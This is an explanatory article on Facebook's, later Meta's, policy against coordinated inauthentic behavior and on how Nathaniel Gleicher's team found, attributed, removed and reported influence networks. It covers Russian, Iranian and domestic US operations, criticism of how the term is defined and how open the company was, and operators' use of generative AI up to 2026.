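# Facebook's takedowns of coordinated inauthentic behavior under Nathaniel Gleicher

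## What Facebook banned and who enforced the ban

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is Facebook's name for a network of accounts, Pages and Groups that relies centrally on fake accounts to mislead people about who is behind it and what it is doing. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bans such networks, removes each one as a whole and publishes its findings. Nathaniel Gleicher, a lawyer and computer scientist who joined the company in 2018, publicly led this work. He announced removals under his own name and defended the policy before Congress and on Twitter. When the company announced its *Threat Report* on the years 2017 to 2020 in May 2021, it said it had removed more than 150 covert operations since 2017.

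### How the policy came about

Facebook has acknowledged that it developed its strategy against influence operations in response to Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2021). The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American accounts on Facebook, Twitter and several other platforms before and after the vote. At the time, the platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team formally in charge of preventing them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021).

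Facebook's first public step was *Information Operations and Facebook*, a paper published on April 27, 2017 by three members of its security staff (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). The paper expanded the security team's job beyond hacking, malware, spam and scams to include "attempts to manipulate civic discourse and deceive people" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, 2017). It estimated that the reach of known operations in 2016 had been "statistically very small" compared with overall engagement on political issues (quoted by the blog emptywheel, 2017). It did not name Russia as the sponsor, and said only that Facebook's data did not contradict the finding of US intelligence.

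In September 2017 Facebook published the number of Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts it had found and what they had spent on advertising. Twitter matched 22 of the roughly 450 accounts Facebook had shared to accounts on its own service. Facebook's later tallies of removals for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" start from September 2017, but the company had not yet used the term publicly. In April 2018 Alex Stamos, then the chief security officer, still justified a further removal by who controlled the accounts, the IRA, rather than by how the accounts behaved. François and douek date the first public use of the term to July 2018, when Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts. Stamos has said that the company had meant to say "activity" but switched to "behavior" to avoid the initials CIA.

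### Gleicher's job

Before joining Facebook, Gleicher was a cybercrime prosecutor at the US Department of Justice, director for cybersecurity policy at the White House's National Security Council, and head of cybersecurity strategy at the security company Illumio, according to the biography in Aspen Institute's *Nathaniel Gleicher*. He joined Facebook in January 2018, according to a staff directory, The Org's *Nathaniel Gleicher*. He started as Head of Cybersecurity Policy and was Head of Security Policy by 2020.

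In December 2018, Gleicher described leading "the team responsible for enforcing against this behavior". Ten months later, Gleicher described the team's role more narrowly, as coordinating a cross-company effort to find and stop information operations. The narrower description better fits the account Gleicher (2019) gave a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher*. Investigators with backgrounds in cybersecurity research, law enforcement and investigative reporting looked for the most sophisticated networks, and data scientists helped them by looking for patterns of malicious activity. Automated systems blocked millions of fake accounts a day, most of them at the moment of creation, so the investigators had fewer accounts to search. Gleicher coordinated these investigations with the company's policy and legal staff and explained the results.

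Civic Integrity, a separate product team, worked on elections and on harms caused by the platform's own design until the company dissolved it in December 2020. Gleicher told the subcommittee that nearly 40 teams contributed to Facebook's election work.

Gleicher is still at Meta, but his job has shifted towards fraud. When the company signed an industry agreement against online scams at a United Nations summit in Vienna in March 2026, Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) quoted him as "Global Head of Counter Fraud". The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's speaker page, *Nathaniel Gleicher*, gives his title as Director and Global Head of Security Policy and Counter-Fraud, and still lists election manipulation as part of his remit. A separate lead has handled day-to-day policy on influence operations for some time. Lindsay Hundley attended in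 that role when Gleicher appeared before Canadian parliamentarians as head of security policy.

### The parts of the rule

Under the definition Facebook adopted in 2019, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) had to meet three conditions. Several Facebook or Instagram assets, meaning accounts, Pages or Groups controlled by a network, had to act together. They had to be engaged in what the policy called inauthentic behavior, and fake accounts had to be "central to the operation".

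Coordination here is between assets, so it can be the work of one person running a dozen invented profiles. Meta's current text refers to assets under the control of "the same individual or individuals". Coordination alone does not break the rules. In *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, Gleicher and Rodriguez called it the bedrock of fundraising campaigns and grassroots organizations, and said the difference is whether a group is open about who it is.

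Facebook's list of "inauthentic behavior" covered misleading people, or Facebook itself, about the identity, purpose or origin of whoever was speaking, the popularity of a post or Page, the purpose of a community, or the source of content. It also covered using assets to evade enforcement. The list did not include false statements about the world, so someone who posted a fabricated story under their real name might break other rules but not this one.

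Under the last condition, fake accounts must be central to the operation. A campaign can therefore mislead people about its backers and still fall short of coordinated inauthentic behavior if real people run its accounts under their own names. One fake profile in a large campaign of real supporters would presumably not be enough, but Facebook published no number or proportion of fake accounts that would be.

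Facebook based the rule on behavior for two reasons. First, most of the material was not provably false, and Gleicher added in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that it would be acceptable political speech if authentic audiences had shared it. Second, Gleicher and Rodriguez observed that posts from deceptive networks were often impossible to tell apart from legitimate political debate, so a filter based on content would also catch people who held the same opinions honestly. In 2016, for example, the IRA created groups on topics such as Black Lives Matter that filled up with sincere posts from real users, as Columbia Journalism Review noted in its coverage of the 2021 threat report. The content of those posts could not have revealed that the IRA ran the groups.

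### The October 2019 update

By the autumn of 2019, Facebook was finding commercial firms, domestic political groups and spammers as well as foreign states. Gleicher argued that people who inflate their own posts at home might call for a different response than foreign interference, and he published a graded scheme.

| Offence | What set it apart | Penalty | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic behavior (IB) | Spam, fake engagement or evasion of enforcement, without a core of fake accounts | Anything from a warning, temporary restriction or down-ranking to removal | No commitment |
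| Domestic CIB | A non-government campaign at home, with fake accounts central | Removal of every account, Page and Group directly involved, real ones included | In a regular report, or at once in urgent or novel cases |
| Foreign or government interference (FGI) | CIB by a foreign actor or on behalf of a government | Removal of everything connected to the operation and to the people and organizations behind it | At the time of removal |

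Facebook applied a separate sanction, which it called "Persona Non Grata", to organizations rather than campaigns. If investigators concluded that an organization existed primarily to run manipulation campaigns, Facebook would permanently ban the entire organization.

If a domestic consultancy runs a fake network, Facebook removes the network and any real accounts "directly involved" in it. If the consultancy was working on behalf of a government, Facebook also removes Pages "connected to" it, including its ordinary business Pages. Gleicher argued for treating governments more harshly because they can combine deception with the power of a state over its own citizens.

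Facebook's claim in the same post that it acted on behavior, not on who the actors were, fairly describes only how it decided whether a violation had occurred. Under this scheme, the penalty and the timing of the announcement then depended on attribution, the judgement of who ran the network, and a permanent ban depended entirely on the nature of the organization.

Meta has since rewritten the definitions. For a time it required that CIB operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and it split FGI into separate clauses for foreign and for government interference. The standard in force in November 2026, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops that requirement. It defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of IB in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. It still covers foreign interference,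 defined as CIB whose operators are in a different country from their audience. It no longer has a separate clause for government interference, so a state that uses a fake network to deceive its own citizens falls under the general ban.

The change from "fake accounts" to "false identities" may have widened the ban. Read literally, the new phrase covers operations that hide behind an invented news brand or a rented account, as well as those that use made-up profiles. But Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) repeats that enforcement depends on deceptive behavior, regardless of what a network posts or whether it is foreign or domestic.

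### Two cases at the edge

On October 11, 2018, less than a month before the US midterm elections, Facebook removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts. The operators were mostly after money. They built networks of Pages using fake accounts or several accounts under the same name, and posted clickbait that led to websites full of advertisements. They put the same posts into dozens of Groups, often hundreds of times in a short period, and used fake accounts to add likes and shares, which moved the posts higher in News Feed. Their bait was sensational political content of whatever slant would draw visitors, rather than the celebrity gossip or natural disasters that earlier spammers had used.

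The result could look to readers just like a political influence operation, and Facebook itself did not clearly separate the two. Gleicher and Rodriguez cited the rules against both spam and CIB, without saying how many assets had broken each. Two months later, Gleicher listed the removal among past announcements "involving coordinated inauthentic behavior". Under the 2019 scheme, much of the removed activity looks more like IB. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (October 2020), Gleicher wrote that a CIB network typically hides who is behind it to manipulate public debate, whereas IB is mainly about getting content in front of more people, often for profit. The report described foreign spammers who used American political themes for this purpose and were easy to mistake for political operatives.

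Before Donald Trump's campaign rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on June 20, 2020, TikTok users and K-pop fans registered for large numbers of free tickets they did not intend to use, so that the campaign would expect a crowd. Engadget reported that many deleted their posts to keep the campaign from noticing, and that some signed up with internet phone numbers to feed it junk data. The effort was a test case for Facebook's rule because it had a political aim and was coordinated and inauthentic in the ordinary sense of those words, but involved no fake network.

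Gleicher argued on Twitter that, as publicly reported, it was not CIB because the participants had not used fake accounts or worked together to mislead users of the platform. The people they misled were campaign staff reading a sign-up form. He was right under the text of the rule, and most of the activity took place on other companies' services anyway. But Facebook's definition keeps little of the everyday meaning of "coordinated inauthentic behavior."

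### The charge that the term is vague

The legal scholar evelyn douek had asked Twitter the Tulsa question, and built a Slate essay around the answer, *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020). In it, douek argued that "coordinated inauthentic behavior" sounds like a technical term for an obvious category, though coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree. It is unclear how many accounts make a network, or whether misstating a location or a financial tie is enough to count as inauthentic. Finally, douek asked readers to imagine followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory using the Tulsa tactics to sign up for a Joe Biden rally, and to consider whether the public would have found that as funny.

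In a second example, the journalist Judd Legum reported that 14 large and supposedly independent Pages drove traffic to the Daily Wire, a conservative site, by posting the same articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook replied that the accounts were not fake and that it reserved the term CIB for the most egregious violations. Months later it conceded that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times reported that fear of seeming biased against conservatives had made the company reluctant to act, which Facebook disputed. To douek, the motive mattered less than outsiders' inability to check it. Platforms hold nearly all the information needed to decide whether an account is fake, so the public has to take the decision on trust.

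The fake-account threshold partly addresses this criticism. It gives the same result for Tulsa and the Daily Wire Pages, two cases with opposite politics, and a critic can predict that result without knowing who benefits. But the threshold only excludes networks that don't use fake accounts. For those that do, someone still has to distinguish CIB from ordinary spam by deciding whether the fake accounts are central or incidental.

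That decision determined how much Facebook disclosed, because it published CIB findings as individual cases but included spam findings only in aggregate figures. François and douek were unimpressed by Facebook's attempts to explain the distinction, including a video of Gleicher beside a whiteboard of dots connected by lines. The *Inauthentic Behavior Report* was more useful because it worked through actual borderline cases. Facebook presented it as the first of a series, but François and douek found that no second report had appeared a year later.

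## How a network was found, attributed, removed and reported

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 Facebook profiles and seven Instagram accounts, the first network to which it publicly applied the term CIB. The network was small, but the company explained the case unusually well. Gleicher (2018) wrote in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that investigators had found the first of these Pages and accounts about two weeks earlier.

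### From a lead to a network

The lead came from Facebook's investigation of the IRA the year before. Investigators were following up thousands of leads from that inquiry and from law enforcement, and some came to nothing because the IRA had also dealt with many legitimate Pages. But one IRA account, disabled in 2017, had shared an event hosted by a Page called "Resisters", and an IRA account had also been one of that Page's administrators for seven minutes. Administrators control a Page, so even a brief appointment is a closer tie than a share or a comment. Investigators uncovered the other accounts from there.

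More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and nearly all of them followed "Aztlan Warriors", "Black Elevation", "Mindful Being" or "Resisters". The other four Pages had at most ten followers each, and the Instagram accounts had none. The network had published more than 9,500 posts and spent about $11,000 on some 150 ads. Its operators hid themselves better than the IRA had in 2016 by using internet phone services and virtual private networks, which conceal where a user is connecting from, and by paying third parties to place their ads.

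Gleicher did not say exactly how the investigators got from "Resisters" to the rest, but he gave more detail about a larger case three weeks later in *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2018). FireEye, a cybersecurity firm, had told Facebook about "Liberty Front Press", a set of Pages and accounts on several services that posed as news and civil society organizations. Investigators tied it to Iranian state media through public website registrations, related IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and Pages that shared administrators. They then found links from "Liberty Front Press" to a second set of accounts, whose operators also tried to hack people and spread malware. Facebook executive Guy Rosen told reporters on a call that the company's automated checks on political advertisers had also flagged some of the ads, according to Digiday's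 *Facebook’s latest ‘inauthentic behavior’ campaign raises questions about user quality*.

### When to remove it

Facebook removes a network all at once so that the operators cannot learn from the first losses and move to their remaining accounts. It therefore leaves known fake accounts online while it investigates. Chad Greene, then Facebook's director of security, explained the trade-off in an essay published with Gleicher's August announcement. He wrote that investigators would usually wait while they were still learning about a network, especially if its operators were skilled and might change course if alerted, and would act once they stopped finding new information. They could remove amateurs sooner because they would probably be able to find them again. If someone's physical safety was threatened, they would act immediately.

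When an event was approaching, Facebook might act early to prevent harm, or wait so that the operators had no time to regroup beforehand. It acted early in July 2018, after "Resisters" created an event called "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest planned for August 10 to 12 in Washington against a "Unite the Right" gathering. The administrators of five legitimate Pages, unaware of who was behind it, had agreed to co-host the protest and had posted practical details such as transport. Facebook disabled the event, contacted those administrators and began notifying the roughly 2,600 users who had shown interest and the more than 600 who had said they would attend.

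Real organizers lost their event page because a fake account had helped to set it up. Meta has since announced rule changes meant to help uninvolved communities, Pages and Groups stay online when a CIB operation has targeted or co-opted them (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025).

Waiting also leaves accounts active for longer. The Iranian activity Facebook removed in August 2018 included accounts it had first discovered in August 2017, whose Pages had about 813,000 followers. Gleicher defended long investigations in general, arguing that early removal makes it harder to see a network's full extent and to coordinate with law enforcement. But he also wrote that Facebook expanded its inquiry into these accounts only in July 2018, as it stepped up work before the US midterms, so the delay seems to have been at least partly a matter of priorities.

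### Why Facebook named no culprit

Stamos, the security chief, explained the company's approach to attribution in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (2018), an essay published with the July announcement. He separated finding the people who ran an operation from tying them to a sponsor such as a state or political organization. To describe degrees of state sponsorship, he borrowed a ten-step scale from the scholar Jason Healey. It runs from "state-prohibited", where a government actively stops attacks from its territory, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are part of the government's own forces. The Russian military intelligence officers who stole and leaked emails in 2016 belonged at the "state-integrated" end. Stamos thought most people placed the IRA somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

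Stamos then described four methods of attribution and applied them to the new network:

- **Political motivation** means comparing what an operation seems to want with the known aims of a government. Stamos thought this suitable for intelligence agencies but not for Facebook, which had no human sources or intercepted communications to test such a guess. The company offered no opinion on the motives behind the July network.
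- **Coordination** means looking for contact between groups that use separate technical infrastructure. Sharing a secret, such as stolen data before its release, is much stronger evidence than interaction in public. The seven-minute administrator counted here, but Facebook had also seen genuine political groups interact with IRA content.
- **Tools, techniques and procedures** are the habits of an operator, from planning to distribution. Some matched those of the IRA. By 2018, however, Facebook and others had described the IRA's methods so widely that anyone could have copied them.
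- **Technical forensics** covers the traces an operation leaves behind, such as shared software or a location. The IRA had sometimes used Russian IP addresses. Investigators found none in the July network, and judged the remaining traces too weak for a confident conclusion.

Facebook therefore named nobody. It gave its technical findings to US law enforcement, which had more information and might later be able to identify the operators. Stamos said they could be the IRA with improved capabilities or a different group. Facebook could remove the accounts either way, because they broke its rule by deceiving people about who ran them.

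Twitter's experience supports this caution. François and douek recount that in 2019 Twitter corrected an earlier disclosure about the IRA, in which it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia. It now associated them with Venezuela. Writers soon left out Facebook's reservation about the July network, however, and François and douek themselves describe the removal as further action against the IRA.

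### Outside leads and outside analysts

Facebook's investigators could see what happened on its own services but usually needed outside help beyond that. Gleicher described this division of labor in a November 2018 essay. Law enforcement agencies could connect accounts using evidence from elsewhere, and could punish people whom Facebook could only ban. Other technology companies saw the same operators on their own platforms. Security firms and academic groups, some under contract, looked for patterns from the outside. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies disinformation, helped with the July case and received details of it before the public did. The lab went a little further than Facebook on attribution, concluding partly from linguistic quirks that at least some of the accounts were probably Russian in origin.

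In *Hoodwinked*, Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah (2020) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, reviewed the 78 networks that Facebook reported between July 2018 and July 2020 and counted where the leads came from. Outside information helped in 29 cases, more than a third. Press and other public reporting accounted for 12, and direct tips from researchers, journalists or security firms for another 12. Three came from another platform, Twitter, and only two from law enforcement. These figures include only the help Facebook chose to credit, so they may understate confidential help from governments.

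A government can also send tips that serve its own interests. In December 2020 Facebook removed rival French and Russian networks that were active in Africa, and linked the French one to people associated with the French military. Politico then revealed that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence about the Russian campaign, as François and douek note. Platforms act on such tips under their own rules, so the removals do not appear in their statistics on formal government requests.

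In February 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which Gleicher's 2018 essay had named as a partner. Meta still sends information to US law enforcement. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had told them about an Iranian network aimed at Americans.

Outside researchers are also less visible in Meta's recent work. In the influence operations chapter of its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), Meta credits OpenAI with the information that led it to one Russian network, and cites the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, which had earlier exposed a sham polling institute used by another. The chapter mentions no research group with early access like DFRLab's in 2018. Meta does post technical indicators from its cases publicly on GitHub. These help other defenders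 recognize the same operators, but are less useful for studying what a network posted.

### The first monthly report

Until 2020, Facebook mostly announced its takedowns case by case. In March of that year, it began collecting them in monthly reports so that people could "see progress we're making in one place". The first report covered five networks removed in February, three of which Facebook had already announced. It classed all five as foreign or government interference.

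The headline totals were 467 Facebook accounts, 1,245 Instagram accounts, 248 Pages, 49 Groups and about $1.2 million in advertising. Facebook's *February 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) gives the figures behind these totals for each network.

| Origin | Facebook accounts | Instagram accounts | Pages | Groups | Accounts following the Pages | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
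| Egypt | 333 | 1,194 | 195 | 9 | About 6.2 million | Under $48,500 |
| Russia | 78 | 4 | 11 | 29 | About 500 | None listed |
| India | 37 | 42 | 32 | 11 | About 29,000 | Under $450 |
| Myanmar and Vietnam | 13 | 0 | 10 | 0 | About 265,600 | About $1,155,000 |
| Iran | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No Pages | None listed |

The Egyptian network accounted for 71% of the Facebook accounts and 96% of the Instagram accounts removed that month. The other networks together had 134 Facebook accounts and 51 Instagram accounts. Facebook traced the Egyptian network to two marketing firms, New Waves and Flexell, and banned both. It had removed their earlier networks in August and October 2019. Facebook's automated systems had already been disabling many of the network's fake accounts, so the count may be large partly because the firms kept replacing accounts they lost.

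The network in Myanmar and Vietnam had only 23 assets but accounted for 96% of the advertising spending. Facebook linked it to two telecom providers, Mytel and Viettel, and a public relations firm. Its Pages posed as independent consumer news about mobile phone companies and criticized the providers' competitors in Myanmar. The caption to one sample image, a chart of incomes and data prices, contains what looks like a leftover note from a content reviewer: "Ignore as it does not violate any of the IS policies." The note would fit a rule that does not depend on content.

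The Russian network adds very little to the totals, and its Pages had about 500 followers. But Facebook linked it to military intelligence, and some of its fake citizen journalists tried to contact policymakers and reporters in and around Ukraine. Account counts can't show whether those attempts worked. A month's totals might be high simply because Facebook caught a marketing firm with a lot of cheap accounts.

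The report also covered "continuous enforcement", Facebook's automated and manual monitoring for operators who came back. In February, this removed 45 Facebook accounts, 25 Instagram accounts and 14 Pages connected to earlier networks. Colliver and colleagues found that 25 of their 78 cases came from continuing investigations or links to assets already removed, and suggested that removal alone did not deter offenders. That is plausible, and New Waves is an example, but known offenders are also easier to recognize, so they will tend to be overrepresented among the networks Facebook finds.

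### From monthly reports to two a year

Facebook kept publishing the monthly reports for two years, though not for every month. The company's list of its disclosures has 20 reports for the 24 months from February 2020 to January 2022 (Meta, 2026). In April 2022, Meta moved to quarterly threat reports with a wider scope. The August 2022 edition, for instance, covered two cyberespionage operations as well as three CIB networks (Peterson, 2022, *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'*).

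Meta published these reports quarterly until May 2025. That August, Meta (2025) said it was changing the format, and in December it published one report covering the second and third quarters. It then switched to two reports a year. Meta attributed the change to growing regulatory demands, including the twice-yearly reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms, and said it wanted to publish on the same schedule. The first report under the new schedule appeared on March 11, 2026, and the second in August.

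The wider reports give more context than single announcements, which Facebook described as often only "a snapshot in time" when it presented its 2021 threat report. But the wider reports also delay disclosure. In 2020 Facebook had promised to announce foreign interference operations when it removed them. On Meta's list, as updated in May 2026, the last separate announcement of a CIB takedown, about Moldova, is from October 2024. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed a Russian network that was attacking the Hungarian opposition. The list has no separate post about it, and Meta described the case in the August report.

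### What outsiders could check

Greene argued that researchers brought information and perspectives Facebook lacked, and could explain the threat to the public. Gleicher wrote in his November 2018 essay that working with DFRLab increased the number of "eyes and ears" looking for abuse. But Facebook gave data on removed networks only to a few partners, chiefly DFRLab and the network analysis firm Graphika. Other researchers had to rely on those partners' reports and on Facebook's summaries and sample posts.

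Twitter published an archive of the accounts and posts it had attributed to state-linked operations. Colliver and colleagues wanted Facebook to offer a similar archive, with different levels of access for different researchers. They accepted that wider release could expose private data or teach others to copy the methods, but argued that without it nobody outside the partner groups could study an operation's tactics or follow it across platforms.

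Using the published figures, the ISD team counted 23,608 assets and about $23 million in advertising across the 78 networks, and found no stated policy on what Facebook did with the money. One network, with 927 assets, had spent more than $9.5 million, around two-fifths of the total. The largest by number of assets, with 1,995 in Indonesia, had spent $4. The team could not explain why Facebook claimed in October 2019 to have announced and removed more than 50 networks in the past year, when its public reports from October 2018 to October 2019 added up to 42.

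They had weaker support for their claim that the reported cases were a small part of a much larger problem. Part of their evidence was that Facebook had removed 3.2 billion fake accounts in six months of 2019. Spammers and fraudsters also use fake accounts, so that figure is a poor measure of how many covert political networks existed. Their better evidence was that researchers with hardly any access to Facebook's data kept finding such networks.

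François and douek identified a more basic problem. Facebook promised that its monthly reports would include information on "all networks" it had removed, but nobody outside the company could verify that they did. A large Chinese operation that researchers called "Spamouflage", for its spam-like methods, appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's CIB reports. Facebook may have classed it as spam, but it gave no explanation. A company could use the spam label to avoid scrutiny or the CIB label to show how hard it was working, though François and douek did not show that Facebook had chosen either label for these reasons.

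They also warned against inferring trends from the numbers. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, compared with 65 for Google, 38 for Twitter and three for Reddit. The companies used different definitions, and nobody knew how many campaigns they had missed. Facebook's count could have been highest because it had the most manipulation, the best investigators or the broadest reporting rule. Being more open also brought Facebook more criticism, which gave other companies little reason to follow its example.

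### Detection after generative AI

In August 2024 Meta thought that generative AI gave deceptive operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains", Chapman (2024) reported for AFP in *Meta fends off AI-aided deception as US election nears*. Meta found that every CIB network in its August 2026 report used AI. The uses ranged from simple profile photos to systems that automatically produced and distributed material.

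One Russian operation invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with fictional staff. The operators used AI to create portraits of the staff and videos of them speaking to the camera, and placed fabricated papers on real academic sites, but only about 200 accounts followed its Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI model that wrote comments to suit each post. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts from that network. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, though Meta did not say how many of those followers were real.

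Meta concluded that behavioral detection still worked. It had identified the networks through behavior, technical traces and connections between accounts, which AI-written text does not easily hide. The Israeli network's comments could all be worded differently, but the accounts posting them still had to gather around the Pages and profiles they were meant to promote. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one group of accounts was easier to detect because it posted identical material within a very short time.

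This evidence comes only from networks that Meta caught. It shows that using AI did not make them undetectable, but a network that hid its behavior would not be in the report. Meta expects how many accounts an operator can run and how quickly it can adapt to matter more than how convincing the content is.

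## Russian, Iranian and domestic operations around elections

The table lists eight networks that Facebook removed around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. The figures come from Gleicher's announcements and Facebook's monthly reports. A follower here is an account that followed at least one of the network's Pages or Instagram accounts, whether or not it saw a particular post.

| Network | Removed | Facebook accounts | Pages | Groups | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
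|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm accounts claimed in the IRA's name | November 2018 | 36 | 6 | 0 | 99 | 65,000 | 1.25 million | $4,500 |
| Ghana and Nigeria, for Russians | March 2020 | 49 | 69 | 0 | 85 | 13,500 | 265,000 | $379 |
| Peace Data (Russia) | August 2020 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 | None | $480 |
| Iranians posing as Americans | October 2018 | 33 | 30 | 3 | 16 | 1.02 million | 28,000 | Under $100 |
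| Iran's state broadcaster | April 2020 | 389 | 118 | 27 | 6 | 318,000 | 135,000 | $1,600 |
| Iranian email operation | October 2020 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 120 | 700 | None listed |
| QAnon-linked (US) | April 2020 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 133,000 | None | Under $1 |
| Rally Forge (US) | October 2020 | 202 | 54 | 0 | 76 | 372,500 | 22,000 | $1.15 million |

### Russia

Two days before the US midterm elections of November 6, 2018, the FBI told Facebook about accounts it believed had foreign links. Facebook blocked about 30 Facebook accounts and 85 Instagram accounts and announced this the next day. Gleicher's *Election Update* (2018) said the company would normally have done more analysis before announcing anything, but wanted people to have the facts before the vote. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) reported that the operators had posted divisive material from all political angles up to the eve of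 the election.

The Washington Times (2018) reported that a website in the name of the IRA's "American Department" was already taking credit, telling Americans that their intelligence agencies were "powerless" and claiming thousands of accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. On election night its operators added a list of Instagram accounts and said that Facebook and the agencies had found only one twenty-fifth of the total. Public records showed the site's owner as Azimut, a Russian company that US prosecutors had accused of passing money to the IRA, so the operators may really have had ties to the IRA. But Facebook had already blocked most of the accounts on the list, and its final count was 141 assets.

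Gleicher (2018), in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, thought the authors had exaggerated and would not say definitively that the IRA was responsible. By March 2020 he was describing both this network and the July 2018 network for which Facebook had named no culprit as activity the company had "attributed to the IRA", but he did not explain what had changed.

Facebook later called such boasts perception hacking, meaning efforts to convince people that an influence operation is large or successful when it is not. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, in late October 2020, Gleicher urged the public to see the campaigns as "small and ineffective". That description fits some of them, but the midterm accounts had about 1.25 million Instagram followers, just over 600,000 of them in the United States. The tactic also makes it hard for a platform to decide whether to make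 an announcement just before an election, because doing so makes the boast more believable but staying silent leaves it unanswered.

In March 2020 Facebook removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria ran on behalf of individuals in Russia. Some of them did not know whom they were working for. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia* (Gleicher, 2020) linked the network to EBLA, a non-governmental organization in Ghana, and to people associated with the IRA's past activity. The operators ran Pages that posed as charities or personal blogs and posted about Black history, fashion, celebrity gossip and police brutality. They did not seem to focus on elections or promote candidates. Around 65% of their Instagram followers, roughly 170,000 accounts, were in the United States, though Gleicher described the network as in the early stages of building an audience. The operators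 may have meant to turn to politics once the audience was large enough, but Facebook removed the network too early to tell.

Before the takedown, Facebook's systems repeatedly rejected this network's attempts to run political ads in the United States because the operators lacked the required authorization. The network spent less than $5 on ads aimed at Americans.

Peace Data, a website that posed as an independent news outlet, recruited real journalists. Its three supposed permanent staff were fictitious and had computer-generated portraits. Stubbs reported for Reuters that the operators used these names to advertise for freelancers and offered up to $75 an article. The site listed 22 contributors, mostly freelancers in the United States and Britain, and there was no sign that they knew who was behind it. It published more than 700 articles in English and Arabic between February and August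 2020. Graphika found that only about 5% of the English articles directly concerned the US election, but thought the operators were trying to build a left-wing audience and steer it away from Joe Biden's campaign.

Facebook, which had acted on an FBI tip, said in its *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) that the Russian network got almost no engagement on the platform. The network's English-language Page had a little over 200 of its 14,000 followers. Gleicher told Reuters that people should know Russian actors were still trying, but should not think "this was a large, successful campaign". The network did persuade real journalists to write for it, which the count of 15 assets leaves out.

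### Iran

Eleven days before the 2018 midterms, Facebook removed 82 Iranian assets that its threat intelligence team had noticed a week earlier. Most of the operators posed as Americans, and a few as Britons. They posted about race relations, immigration and opposition to President Trump. In *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*, Gleicher (2018) reported some overlap with the Iranian accounts Facebook had removed in August, but no ties to the Iranian government.

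More than a million accounts followed the network's Pages, about as many as followed the midterm Instagram accounts. Its operators advertised seven events, but only 110 people expressed interest in any of them, and Facebook could not confirm that any took place. The first event was scheduled for February 2016, so part of the network was probably active throughout that year's presidential election.

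In April 2020, Facebook removed a network of 540 assets that it linked to Iran's state broadcaster (*April 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report*, 2020). The operators invented local charities and news outlets in 18 countries, including Bangladesh and Zimbabwe, and sometimes reused content from Iranian state media. The network had links to others that Facebook had removed in August 2018, January 2019 and March 2019. It posted about the Occupy movement and the 2012 US elections, which suggests that some of it had been on the site for about eight years.

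The Iranian operation that attracted the most attention in 2020 hardly used Facebook. In October, voters in several US states received threatening emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The senders claimed to have hacked into voting systems, and Gleicher treated this unsupported claim as another case of perception hacking. After a tip from the FBI, Facebook found a single fake account, created that month, that had tried to spread the claim. Investigators then found connections to people associated with the Iranian government, as well as other assets that had been largely inactive since May 2019 and focused mainly on Israel. The network reached very few people on Facebook.

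From early 2021 Facebook found more Iranian networks with no apparent link to a state body. It traced some to academics or to people who had taught English as a foreign language. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) could not tell whether new groups had started running such networks or the old ones had become better at hiding their sponsors. Iranian operators also continued to impersonate Americans. In August 2026 Meta reported an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts with about 79,400 followers and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them.

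### American operators

In April 2020 Facebook removed a small network that it linked to individuals associated with QAnon. The operators used invented people to run Pages and Groups and to like and comment on the network's own posts so that they looked more popular. They wrote about the coming presidential election, COVID-19, and antisemitic and anti-Asian conspiracy theories, and some also sold T-shirts. The network had 20 accounts and spent less than a dollar on advertising, but its Pages had 133,000 followers.

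The same month, Facebook removed 35 assets linked to VDARE, an anti-immigration website, and to people associated with The Unz Review, a similar site. The network's Pages had about 207,700 followers, and it had spent around $114,000 on ads. In both cases, Facebook acted because the networks used fake identities.

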